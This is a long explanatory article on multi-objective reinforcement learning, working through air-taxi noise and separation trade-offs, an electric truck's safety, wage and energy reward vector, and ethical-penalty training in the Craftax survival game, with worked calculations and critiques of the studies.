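The simulation also combines three different aircraft. The noise figures are for NASA's four-rotor design, the energy figures are for an 1,800-kilogram tilt-propeller aircraft, and the simulated aircraft fly like a Eurocopter EC135, a conventional helicopter. The results can show how the objectives conflict, but they do not predict how any real air taxi would perform.

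### The trade-offs

Murthy and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 updates and tested it in 100 runs. They used policies with a single objective as reference points. Agents trained on energy alone never left the lowest level, those trained on noise alone flew at 3,000 feet, and those trained on separation alone spread out over all five levels.

Noise and separation conflict because the quietest level can hold only a limited number of aircraft. In the January study, every aircraft stayed at 3,000 feet once noise had a weight of 0.7 or more, and losses of separation increased. In the later study, a noise weight of 0.2 was enough to keep aircraft at the top level despite persistent conflicts. Presumably a lower weight was enough because distant neighbours now counted for less, which made the whole separation penalty smaller. With less weight on noise, the agents climbed, descended briefly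 to avoid a conflict and climbed again.

Noise and energy were harder to combine than separation and energy. The first 500 feet of climb cut the noise of a flyover by 2.3 decibels and the last 500 by only 1.2, for the same 5 percent of energy. Higher levels are quieter but take more energy, so no level dominates another on these two objectives, and the agents tended to pick one level and stay there. With separation and energy, the agents flew low by default and climbed only to avoid each other, so several policies had few losses of separation and few climbs.

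### Does safety come first?

In the abstract of a revised version of the later study, Murthy and colleagues put safe separation first and leave the balance between noise and energy to local policy. Their reward doesn't enforce this ranking because it is a weighted sum. A large enough reduction in noise or energy use can make up for a loss of separation.

If separation and noise each have a weight of 0.5, an agent loses 0.05 points per time step when it is within 150 metres of one other aircraft at the same altitude. If it drops from 3,000 to 2,500 feet to avoid that aircraft, it loses 0.09 points per step for the extra noise, so it scores higher by staying at 3,000 feet. On this calculation, avoiding the other aircraft raises the score only when separation has a weight above about 0.64. In the experiments, noise began to dominate at 0.8, perhaps because a close encounter lasts seconds while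 the extra noise lasts for the whole detour.

A weight of 0.9 comes closer to the ranking, since dropping one level then lowers the reward by 0.018 points per step and the encounter lowers it by 0.09. But if the levels in between were full and the agent had to go down to 1,000 feet, the extra noise would lower the reward by 0.1, and losing separation would again give the higher reward.

Murthy and colleagues also set one of the three weights to zero in every experiment. When they explored the balance between noise and energy, they gave separation a weight of zero, which reverses their ranking of the objectives.

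An operator could still apply the ranking afterwards by rejecting every policy with too many losses of separation and comparing the rest on noise and energy. This threshold rule works on the measured vector whatever reward the agents trained on. However, the operator could choose only among policies that had learned at most two of the three objectives.

Another option is to remove an objective from the reward. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* places a separate safety filter over a learned policy. Similarly, *Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility* (2025) plans only flight paths that comply with local noise rules.

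### Who hears the aircraft

A single noise component, such as a total or average for the city, does not show which neighbourhoods bear the noise or how fairly it is shared between groups. Gao and colleagues planned air traffic for the whole of Austin, divided into 292 communities, and compared two rules for a similar amount of traffic. When they minimised the average noise increase, annoyance in some central communities was extremely high. When they gave priority to the worst-affected communities, annoyance was spread much more evenly, but in their comparison of complete designs this kind of fairness considerably reduced the share of demand that the network could serve.

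People near the landing sites are also poorly represented. Murthy and colleagues mainly use the noise of level flight, but NASA's data include a separate formula for aircraft coming in to land. At 1,000 feet, it gives 83.1 decibels, 9 more than level flight, so one landing aircraft delivers about as much sound energy as eight level flyovers. The one-hour figure in these studies also doesn't adjust for time of day, whereas a common aviation measure adds 10 decibels to every flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

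### More traffic

Neither study varies the number of aircraft, so neither shows how the trade-offs change as traffic grows. Under the noise formula, doubling the traffic at a given altitude adds 3 decibels, and moving every aircraft from 1,000 to 3,000 feet offsets a 4.6-fold increase in traffic. Gao and colleagues computed 2,500 traffic plans and found that the noise increase a city accepts largely determines how much demand it can serve. Energy starts to matter when both the accepted noise increase and the demand served are high.

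Chen and colleagues provide figures for safety, though their agents change speed instead of altitude. They limited the number of aircraft passing through each bottleneck in 200 seconds and estimated the rate of collisions, with a target of 0.94 per 100,000 flight hours. The learned controller's estimated rate was 0.66 with 7 aircraft, 3.70 with 8 and 23.88 with 9. A simple rule-based controller met the target with at most 4 aircraft, and without any controller the limit was 1. In the heaviest traffic, with 11 aircraft, the rule-based controller's rate of 673 was over four times the rate without a controller.

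### Collisions too rare to count

These rates are not counts of simulated collisions, which are too rare for that. Chen and colleagues counted near misses and multiplied them by two factors:

$$\text{collisions} = 0.005038 \times 0.005 \times \text{near misses}$$

The first factor is the share of near misses that end in a collision, estimated from 1,000 simulated flight hours without any controller. The second is the share of near misses that would remain if the aircraft had an onboard collision-avoidance system. By this formula, the target rate allows one near miss every 2.7 flight hours.

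Both factors are uncertain. A controller may resolve the easy conflicts and leave the more dangerous ones, so a larger share of its near misses could end in collisions. The onboard system described in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) orders aircraft to climb or descend, which could send an aircraft into an occupied level in layered airspace like Austin's. If the system left 5 percent of near misses unresolved instead of 0.5 percent, the learned controller's rate with 7 aircraft would rise from 0.66 to 6.6, seven times the target.

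Murthy and colleagues count losses of separation and do not estimate collisions. Even if 100 test runs (13,600 flights) produced no losses, the true rate could still be as high as one in 4,500 flights at 95 percent confidence, assuming each flight were an independent trial. The flights are far from independent, because the main tests repeat the training scenario, with the same routes and take-off times. The revised version adds tests on traffic that the agents had not seen in training. More simulated traffic would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but it would not reveal hazards that the simulator leaves out.

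## Heavy trucks: one agent trained for many trade-offs

Murthy and colleagues trained a separate air-taxi policy for each set of weights they examined. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (the truck study), Deepthi Pathare, Leo Laine and Morteza Haghir Chehreghani trained a single driving agent that takes the weights as part of its input. A haulage company could then change the balance between safety, time and energy without retraining the agent. The study first appeared in January 2026, and the results below come from the October 2026 revision.

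### The highway and the reward vector

The agent drives a simulated 44-tonne electric truck along three kilometres of highway in SUMO, a traffic simulator. About 80% of the other vehicles are cars and the rest are trucks. In medium traffic, seven other vehicles share a 400-metre stretch of road with the agent's truck, and in heavy traffic thirteen do.

The agent chooses among eight actions. It can set the gap to the vehicle ahead to one, two or three seconds, raise or lower its desired speed by one metre per second, keep its current settings, or move one lane to the left or right. A lane change takes four seconds and every other action lasts one. Conventional control software calculates the acceleration and carries out the lane changes, so the agent never steers or brakes directly. A run ends when the truck arrives or collides, or after 200 actions.

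After each action the agent receives a reward vector with three components, all in euros:

$$\mathbf{r} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.41 \text{ on arrival} \;-\; 1000 \text{ on collision} \\ -\,\text{driver cost} \\ -\,\text{energy cost} \end{pmatrix}$$

The driver costs 50 euros an hour and electricity costs 50 cents a kilowatt-hour. The arrival bonus represents the revenue from the trip, and the collision penalty is the share of the damage that the truck's owner pays under an insurance policy.

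*Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026) describes how the researchers arrived at the vector in stages. Their earliest reward combined the truck's speed with bonuses and penalties for particular events. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024), they replaced it with the total cost of operating the truck, as a single number. They tried to improve the results by weighting the parts of that total, rescaling them, and using curriculum learning, which orders training from easier tasks to harder ones. The vector is still in euros but has three totals instead of one.

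Driver cost and energy cost conflict because a faster truck saves wages and uses more electricity. For a truck at a constant speed of $v$ metres per second on an empty, flat road, the study's figures give a cost per metre of

$$\frac{50}{3600\,v} + \frac{0.5}{3{,}600{,}000}\left(2590 + 3.6\,v^{2}\right)$$

The first term is wages. In the second, 2,590 newtons is the rolling resistance and $3.6v^2$ is the air resistance. The sum is lowest when $v^3$ is about 13,889, which means a speed of 24.04 metres per second (87 kilometres per hour). At that speed, driving three kilometres costs 3.68 euros, which the truck study uses as a benchmark. The arrival bonus is 1.2 times this amount, so it looks like cost plus a 20 percent margin.

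If the price of electricity doubled, the cheapest speed would fall to about 19.1 metres per second, as it would if the weight on energy doubled relative to the weight on driver cost. Since both components are already in euros, a company that only wants to minimise its bill should weight them equally, and has a reason to change the weights when prices change. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggested using multi-objective learning this way to handle changing petrol and electricity prices.

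### Three predictions instead of one

The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains two neural networks together. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. In ordinary PPO the critic predicts a single number, but in the truck study it predicts three, one for each component of the reward vector.

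The actor receives the weights along with its observations of the road. One small network processes the observations, another processes the weights, and the actor combines their outputs element by element. It then produces three scores for each action, one per objective, and uses the weights again to merge them into one set of probabilities. The actor can therefore choose different actions in the same traffic situation when the weights differ.

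After a batch of driving, the researchers compute an advantage for each objective, a measure of how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic had predicted. Only then do they apply the weights:

$$A = w_1 \hat{A}_1 + w_2 \hat{A}_2 + w_3 \hat{A}_3$$

Suppose the agent speeds up, and the driver cost is two cents lower than predicted and the energy cost three cents higher, with no effect on safety. The advantages for safety, driver cost and energy cost are then 0, 0.02 and −0.03. If their weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined advantage is 0.006, and the agent becomes more likely to speed up in that situation. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined advantage is −0.014, and the agent becomes less likely to do so.

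PPO makes this change by maximising

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip removes any incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, so one unusual batch cannot change the policy too much.

For a single fixed set of weights, this approach should lead to the same policy as ordinary training on a weighted sum. The benefits are that one network can serve many sets of weights, and an engineer can see which of the three predictions was wrong. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly uses preference weights to let a car adapt its driving style to its user while it is on the road.

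### Choosing weights to train on

There are infinitely many sets of weights, and the agent can practise on only a few. The goal is a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of weights. It can be much smaller than the Pareto front because one policy is often the best for a range of weights.

The method for building the set comes from *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023). It searches for corner weights, which are the points where the best known policy changes. The price of 50 dollars a tonne at which plants A and B tied in the first section is an example. Settings with all the weight on one objective also count as corners.

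Corner weights are enough because the known policies fall furthest short of the best possible policy at one of them. With two objectives, each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against the weight on the first objective. Between two neighbouring corners, a single known policy is best, so the best known score is a straight line. The best possible score is the highest of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two scores is therefore largest at one of the two corners.

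Alegre and colleagues choose among the corners by estimating how much each one could improve. They build a combined policy that, in every state, takes the action with the highest predicted value under any known policy. It is at least as good as each policy it combines. They use this to prove that the method reaches a complete coverage set in a finite number of rounds, or comes within a bounded distance of one if the underlying learner is imperfect.

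PPO doesn't estimate the value of each action, so the truck study uses each action's probability instead and picks the action with the highest probability under any known policy. The researchers describe this adaptation as heuristic. A policy can give a high probability to a bad action, so the proof does not apply to this version.

Training took 100 rounds of 10,000 steps each. At the start of each run, the agent received either the newly chosen corner weight or one from an earlier round, with equal probability. Reusing earlier weights lets the agent keep practicing trade-offs it has already learned.

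### A vector that no weights select

This method can find only policies that are best for some weighted sum, so it misses undominated ones like plant D in the first section. Suppose three policies have the value vectors (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), where higher is better. With weights of $w$ and $1-w$, they score $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. The middle policy is undominated, but one of the other two always scores at least 5, so (4, 4) never scores highest.

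An agent that has learned only the outer two policies would find a corner at equal weights, where both score 5. It would train at those weights and never settle on (4, 4), which scores 4. A policy worth (6, 6) would score 6, so the agent could find it, and the new corners would be at weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

If only long-run averages matter, a company can avoid this problem by mixing policies, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest for finished agents. A company that tosses a coin before every trip to choose between the two outer policies will average (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Hayes and colleagues note that random mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set can, on average, match or beat any policy on the Pareto front.

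But each trip produces either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). If a customer needs at least 3 on both objectives every time, (4, 4) always succeeds and the coin toss always fails. Hayes and colleagues give two examples: patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and no good average could justify a chance of opening a reservoir's gates and flooding the town below. Mixing makes more sense for wages and electricity, because a company pays for them over thousands of trips.

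The same three vectors show how much a set of policies' rating depends on the measure used. One common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that the researcher picks. With two objectives, it is an area. Measured from (0, 0), the outer two vectors give an area of zero because each is zero on one objective, and adding (4, 4) raises the area to 16. Expected utility is the best policy's score for each set of weights, averaged over the weights. If all weights are equally likely, it is 7.5 with or without (4, 4).

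Hayes and colleagues prefer measures of the second kind because hypervolume is hard for a user to interpret. The truck study reports expected utility, which suits its method but cannot detect policies like (4, 4) that the method misses.

### The trade-offs in medium traffic

To test the trained agent, the researchers gave it 500 evenly spaced sets of weights and let it drive five times with each. They then dropped every policy that had a collision or that another policy dominated. In medium traffic, 22 policies remained. The table shows six of them, with averages over the five runs.

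| Arrivals in five runs | Average speed (metres per second) | Energy cost (euros) | Driver cost (euros) | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 2.78 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.42 | 2.65 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 1.24 | 2.41 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.78 | 2.15 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 2.16 | 1.85 | 4.01 |

The policy in the top row crawls until time runs out. It has the lowest total because the simulation stops counting the driver's wages after 200 seconds, when they have reached 2.78 euros. On a real road the wages would continue and the freight would still be undelivered. A weighted sum can still favour this policy. Compared with the policy at 20.8 metres per second, it saves 1.82 euros of electricity, costs 0.82 euros more in wages and loses the 4.41 bonus. If safety and driver cost have equal weights, crawling scores higher once energy has more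 than about 59 percent of the total weight.

Half of the 22 policies arrived in at most three of their runs. The policy that arrived only once has almost the same costs as a mix of four crawling trips and one normal trip, which would average 0.45 euros for energy and 2.65 euros for the driver. Presumably one of its trips cost nearly four euros and the others about 2.90, so none of them cost the average of 3.07 euros.

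The other 11 policies arrived every time. From the slowest of these to the fastest, the energy cost rises by 38 cents and the driver cost falls by 30. Their total costs are all between 3.90 and 4.02 euros, with standard errors of 3 to 7 cents, so chance could account for much of the difference in totals. The formula for an empty road may explain the small range, since it gives a trip cost of 3.76 euros at 20 metres per second, only 8 cents above the minimum.

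In heavy traffic, 5 of 17 policies always completed the trip, at total costs of 3.77 to 3.81 euros. The cheapest policy in every traffic setting cost 0.0012 euros per metre, which matches the benchmark to four decimal places. The agent therefore drives economically when it completes the trip, but it offers a company a narrower choice than one might expect from 22 policies. *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of such agents, which often cover few of the possible trade-offs and give users imprecise control over them.

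### Collisions and comparisons with other methods

Every policy on these fronts has a collision rate of zero, because the researchers removed the others. They explain that an early collision can make the costs very low. A crash ends the run and stops the spending on wages and electricity, so a truck that crashed in its first second would dominate every truck that arrived if only those two costs were compared.

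Five runs are also too few to measure a collision rate. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59 percent chance of completing five trips without a crash. Pooling the 110 runs behind the medium-traffic front does not help either, since the researchers selected those policies for having no crashes.

The truck study compares its agent with a baseline that chooses weights the same way but learns with a deep Q-network. This is a neural-network version of the Q-learning in the power-station study. After 500,000 steps in medium traffic, the PPO agent had more collision-free policies and a wider range of trade-offs than the baseline. The PPO agent's expected utility was 0.34, against −0.16 for the baseline, and its mean utility was −0.30, against −22.7.

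Collisions probably explain the large gap in mean utility. If safety has a third of the weight on average, one crash lowers utility by 333 points. Ignoring discounting, a mean of −22.7 would then correspond to about seven crashes in 100 runs, and −0.30 to one in 500 or fewer. This estimate is rough, and the baseline's figure has a margin of plus or minus 21.

Some of the crash avoidance that appears to come from the reward's safety component comes from rules. A fixed rule blocks any lane change that would take the truck off the road or leave too small a gap to the vehicles around it. When the researchers removed this rule, fewer collision-free policies remained on the front. The rule covers only lane changes, and the conventional controller keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead.

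### Arriving and not crashing in one number

The truck study's first component, which it describes as safety, also includes success at the main task. The ratio of the crash penalty to the arrival bonus is fixed at 1,000 to 4.41, so one crash cancels the bonus from about 227 arrivals. A user can change the weight on the component but not this ratio.

Two trucks with very different driving records can have the same safety value. A truck that arrives on 996 of 1,000 trips and crashes on the other four averages 0.39. So does a truck that never crashes but arrives on only 89 trips and runs out of time on the other 911. A buyer who saw only the value vector might be able to tell the trucks apart by their costs, but not by the safety component.

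When the researchers evaluate the agent, they separate arrivals from collisions, plotting the arrival rate next to the costs and using collisions as grounds for exclusion. The reward could also separate them if it were a vector of four components: arrivals, collisions, driver cost and energy cost. A fourth component would leave more pairs of policies unranked and give the agent more weights to explore. But a company could then set a limit on collisions without also deciding how much a late delivery matters.

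The vector also omits two safety penalties that Pathare lists in the earlier total-cost reward, one for near collisions and one for driving off the road. Near collisions happen more often than collisions, so they would provide more evidence in a short test.

### Collision penalties in earlier driving research

Earlier studies often penalized crashes much less, relative to the rewards for driving, than this one did. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stayed parked and for one that drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed received the higher total.

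In a 2019 study of highway driving, the agent lost 10 points for a collision and earned 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, so 20 overtakings offset a crash. In another study from that year, the agent also lost 10 points for a collision but earned up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, so about a fifth of a second of good driving offset a crash.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or the components until the agent drove acceptably. A penalty chosen this way reflects what helped one learning program during one experiment, and a team can choose it without asking how bad a crash is.

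Knox and colleagues also propose a test for how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

We can apply the test to the truck study using equal weights. A successful trip at the cheapest speed is worth 4.41 − 3.68 = 0.73 euros. Staying parked until time runs out is worth −2.78, and crashing halfway is worth about −1,001.84. Driving and staying parked score equally at about 285 successful trips per crash. At three kilometres a trip, driving scores higher if the truck crashes less than once every 855 kilometres. A truck that covers 100,000 kilometres a year could crash 116 times and still score higher than one that stayed parked.

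This is still stricter than any of the nine earlier reward functions. Knox and colleagues found that even under the most cautious of these, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. But the truck's limit also depends on the weights. With 1 percent of the weight on safety and 99 percent on driver cost, it loosens to about one crash every 23 kilometres.

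The truck study's penalty is an amount the owner would really pay, so its origin is clearer than that of a number found by trial and error. But it leaves out what a crash costs everyone else. Knox and colleagues point out that governments already put a price on small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was 11.6 million dollars per life. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, a penalty of 1,000 euros covers a crash with a one in 11,600 chance of killing someone, with nothing left for injuries or damage.

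A much higher penalty could make training harder, because an agent that still drives badly may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

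## A survival game: harm that averages conceal

In the truck study's reward, about 227 successful trips offset one crash. A haulage company may accept that for repair bills, but good conduct in one run can't bring back an animal killed in an earlier one. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, August 2026) compares ways of training agents when good runs can't offset harmful ones. It uses a computer game, and each run is one full game.

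### Averaging before or after applying the rule

Suppose two agents each play ten games and score 30 points in every one. The steady agent kills one harmless animal in each game, while the erratic agent kills none in nine games and ten in the tenth. Both average 30 points and one violation per game, so they have the same average value vector, (30, 1), and any utility function applied to that vector gives them the same utility.

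Now suppose a game's points count only if the game has at most one violation. All of the steady agent's games count, so it still averages 30. The erratic agent gets nothing for its tenth game and averages 27. The averages now differ because the rule applies to each game before the points are averaged.

Researchers call the first order of calculation scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). If $\mathbf{G}$ is the value vector of a single run and $u$ is the utility function, then

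$$\text{SER} = u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right]$$

With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. If each violation subtracts 5 points, both agents score 25 in either order, and they would still tie under any other penalty.

ESR does not always favour the steady agent. If the limit is zero violations, none of the steady agent's games count but nine of the erratic agent's still do, so the steady agent scores 0 and the erratic agent 27. Someone therefore has to choose both the limit and the order of calculation.

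Hayes and colleagues explain the choice between SER and ESR with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter can plan for a good average. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time, so ESR is the right criterion. They note that most research on multi-objective learning has used SER.

A tester can also average the violations in only the worst tenth of all runs. Statisticians call this measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is 1 violation for the steady agent and 10 for the erratic agent.

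### Three dilemmas in Craftax

Craftax is a survival game in which an agent gathers food and materials, makes tools, fights monsters and explores nine floors. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game as a fast test for learning agents. An agent earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time it completes each of 65 achievements in a game. It also gains a tenth of a point for each point of health it recovers and loses a tenth for each point of health it loses. The designers first gave every achievement one point, but agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out, so they made the harder achievements worth more.

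Singh and colleagues keep this score as the first component of their reward vector and add an ethical penalty as the second. The penalty is −10 at any step with a violation and 0 otherwise. A game's value vector is therefore [game return, ethical penalty]. They defined three dilemmas, each with its own kind of violation:

- In No Killing, a violation is killing a passive creature such as a cow, a bat or a snail. These are easy food, but the agent can also grow plants.
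- In Sustainability, the agent may take eight units of wood per game, and every further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, a violation is killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away. Closer kills count as self-defence.

An agent with no ethical penalty averaged 37.1 points. It killed a passive creature in 95 percent of games and took about five units of wood too many. But it broke the third rule, Proportional Force, only about 14 times in a million steps, or roughly once in 220 games. That rule therefore hardly restricts the agent and provides little information about the training methods.

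### Four ways to train

The simplest method adds the penalty to the game score. Singh and colleagues tried ending the game at the first violation, ending it at the fourth, and letting it continue. The second method is a weighted sum with five weights on the penalty, from 0.1 to 10. If the game return has a weight of 1, a violation subtracts between 1 and 100 points.

The third method puts a limit on the average. If $R$ is the game return, $C$ is the number of violations in a game and $d$ is the limit, the agent should

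$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a price $\lambda$ for each violation and adjusts the price during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the recent average number of violations and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight on violations rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never goes under zero. At any moment the agent still learns from a weighted sum. The designer doesn't have to guess the weight, but the method would treat the steady and the erratic agent alike.

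The fourth method applies a threshold rule to each game. For a game with return $R$ and $v$ violations, the utility is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R \;-\; c\,v$$

where $k$ is the number of violations allowed and $c$ is a charge for each one. The function $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below. The game return therefore counts almost fully up to the limit and hardly at all beyond it. For limits of one, two and four violations, the charge is 1 point. For a limit of zero, it is 10.

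The table applies three of these rules to a game with a return of 34 points.

| Violations in the game | Penalty of 10 points | Weighted sum, lowest weight | Threshold rule, limit of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 24 | 33 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 14 | 32 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 31 | −3.0 |

Singh and colleagues estimate that a violation in No Killing earns the agent about 2.5 points. Killing is therefore usually worthwhile at a penalty of 1 point but never at a penalty of 10. Under the threshold rule, the first kill is worthwhile, but the second forfeits almost the whole game.

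A stricter rule ranks the objectives. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to maximise the first reward, then the second without reducing the first. With ethics ranked first, such an agent would give up any number of points to make a violation slightly less likely. A threshold avoids this by treating everything within the limit as acceptable, apart from the small penalty.

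To train on the threshold rule, Singh and colleagues keep running totals of both components and reward the agent at each step with the change in utility. Suppose the agent has 20 points and one violation when it kills a second cow. Its utility drops from about 19 to about −2, so the reward for that step is about −21. Over a game these changes add up to the utility of the final totals. The agent also receives the running totals as input, because the best action near a cow depends on whether it has already killed one.

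The changes add up exactly only without discounting, but the main experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues found that discounting could shift the average return by 3 or 4 points, about as much as an agent gives up to stay within a limit of one kill. Comparisons of return between the threshold rule and the other methods are therefore approximate.

### The same averages

Singh and colleagues trained 183 agents, including those for variants and control experiments, with three agents per setting, each starting from a different random seed. Each agent trained for a billion steps, which Matthews and colleagues equate to more than six years of non-stop human play. Singh's team then tested all the agents in a version of the game that records violations without penalising them or ending the game. The tests produced about 2,400 complete games per setting.

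The tests count every creature killed. The game's own achievement list would have been easier to use, but it records each type of creature only once per game, so an agent that killed ten cows would have looked the same as one that killed one.

The four methods lie on the same front when judged by average return and average violations. Every method lost 5 or 6 points of return when violations in No Killing were brought close to zero, which left about 84 percent of the unrestricted agent's return. Singh and colleagues expected this, because a method that trains on averages should already do as well as possible on averages. If the threshold rule had done better here, they would have suspected that the other methods were badly tuned.

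For an operator who wants no killing, the simple penalty was enough. Agents that lost 10 points per violation and continued playing after each one averaged 31.8 points and killed a creature in about 1 percent of games. The threshold rule with a limit of zero led to killings in even fewer games but averaged 30.9 points. The rule's advantage must therefore come from cases where the operator tolerates some violations and cares how they are spread.

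### The worst games

Singh and colleagues therefore compared agents with similar returns in No Killing.

| Training method | Average return | Games with any kill (percent) | Games with more than one kill (percent) | Average kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, limit of one per game | 34.2 | 56 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Constraint, average of 0.5 per game | 34.3 | 48 | 1.3 | 1.14 |
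| Weighted sum, lowest weight | 35.3 | 76 | 13.8 | 2.20 |

The paper's two tables appear to give different figures for the share of games with any kill under the threshold rule, 48 percent and 56 percent. The higher figure fits the rest of the data. The agent committed 1.7 violations per 1,000 steps and games averaged about 328 steps, which makes about 0.56 violations per game. Since this agent almost never killed twice in a game, about 56 percent of its games must have had a kill.

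The threshold rule worked as designed. Only 0.4 percent of its games went over the limit, and none had three kills. With the weighted sum, about one game in seven went over, and the worst tenth of games averaged twice the limit.

However, that second comparison exaggerates the difference. Singh and colleagues consider it generous to the weighted sum because the weighted-sum agent has a higher return. But a higher return in this game generally comes with more killing, so we would expect that agent to have worse games too. Another weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, had a worst-tenth average of only 1.18. A weight between those used for the two weighted-sum agents would have made a fairer test.

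The constraint is a better comparison because its return is almost the same, and the gap here is much smaller. With the constraint, 1.3 percent of games went over the limit of one kill, compared with 0.4 percent, and the worst tenth had 1.14 kills, compared with 1.04. The difference in the worst tenth is larger than chance would likely produce, even with three agents per method. But the constraint only required an average of 0.5, and few games went over the limit even so.

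Agents under the constraint also killed slightly fewer creatures, roughly 500 per 1,000 games compared with about 560 under the threshold rule. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one game does not restore a creature killed in another. If so, the total number of deaths matters as well as how they are spread across games. The threshold rule limits the harm in any one game, but it lets the agent kill once in every game for a penalty smaller than the gain.

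Higher limits did not help the agent, because most of the benefit of killing comes from the first kill. Raising the limit from one kill to two and then four lowered the average return from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2, and raised the worst-tenth average from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. The limit of one dominates the others on these two measures.

### Was it the rule or the extra information?

The agents trained on the threshold rule, unlike the others, could also see their running totals. To test whether this information explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave it to agents trained on a weighted sum. One such setting had an average return of 32.5 and a worst-tenth average of 1.12. The ordinary weighted sum had a similar worst-tenth average, 1.18, with an average return of 32.9. The extra information alone did not produce the threshold rule's 1.04, so the researchers attribute the result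 to the rule.

This agrees with the mathematics, because a weighted sum penalizes a second kill as much as the first, so the agent gains nothing by counting its kills. The control would be more convincing at a return of 34.2, where the threshold rule operated. At 32.5 the agents presumably killed less often, which should have made their worst games less harmful, but those games were still slightly worse.

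### Sustainability and a learned copy of the rule

The gap looks much larger in Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the constraint's agents exceeded one violation in 55 percent of games and averaged 3.73 violations in the worst tenth. The threshold rule's figures were 10 percent and 1.14.

Those last two figures cannot both come from a single set of games. If a tenth of the games have at least two violations, the worst tenth must average at least two. Both figures can be correct only as averages over agents that behaved very differently, and training did collapse for one seed in this dilemma. An extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points against a charge of 1, so the agents had little reason to use their allowance. The result agrees with the No Killing result but is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests.

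Singh and colleagues also tried replacing the formula with a learned copy. They labelled which game in each pair was better under a strict version of the rule, then trained a small network to reproduce the labels. In Proportional Force, no game in the training data had more than one violation. For a game with 40 points, the network scored three violations at −21.9 and one at −26.2, so it ranked the worse game higher. Agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points and became no safer. Learning a rule from examples adds a source of error when the designer can already state the rule.

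The study covers only one game, and some of its definitions are crude. For example, an agent that shoots back at a distant archer breaks the rule on proportional force. The researchers plan to compare their method with one that enforces a hard limit. Similar tests on other tasks have had mixed results.

### When safe runs are rare

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) proposed such a hard limit. The agent starts each run with a safety budget and always sees how much is left. Once the budget is gone, every further step carries a very large penalty. They argue that some tasks need this because a plane that lands safely 99 percent of the time is not safe enough. *SteinGate* (July 2026) presents a method that responds to the same problem, and notes that a limit on the average lets many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe.

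In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how often this happens with standard methods. Their simulated robots move among hazards, with a limit of 25 units of safety cost per run. Across three navigation tasks and five training methods, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the agents also exceeded the limit on average. One method stayed within it, averaging 19 units, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

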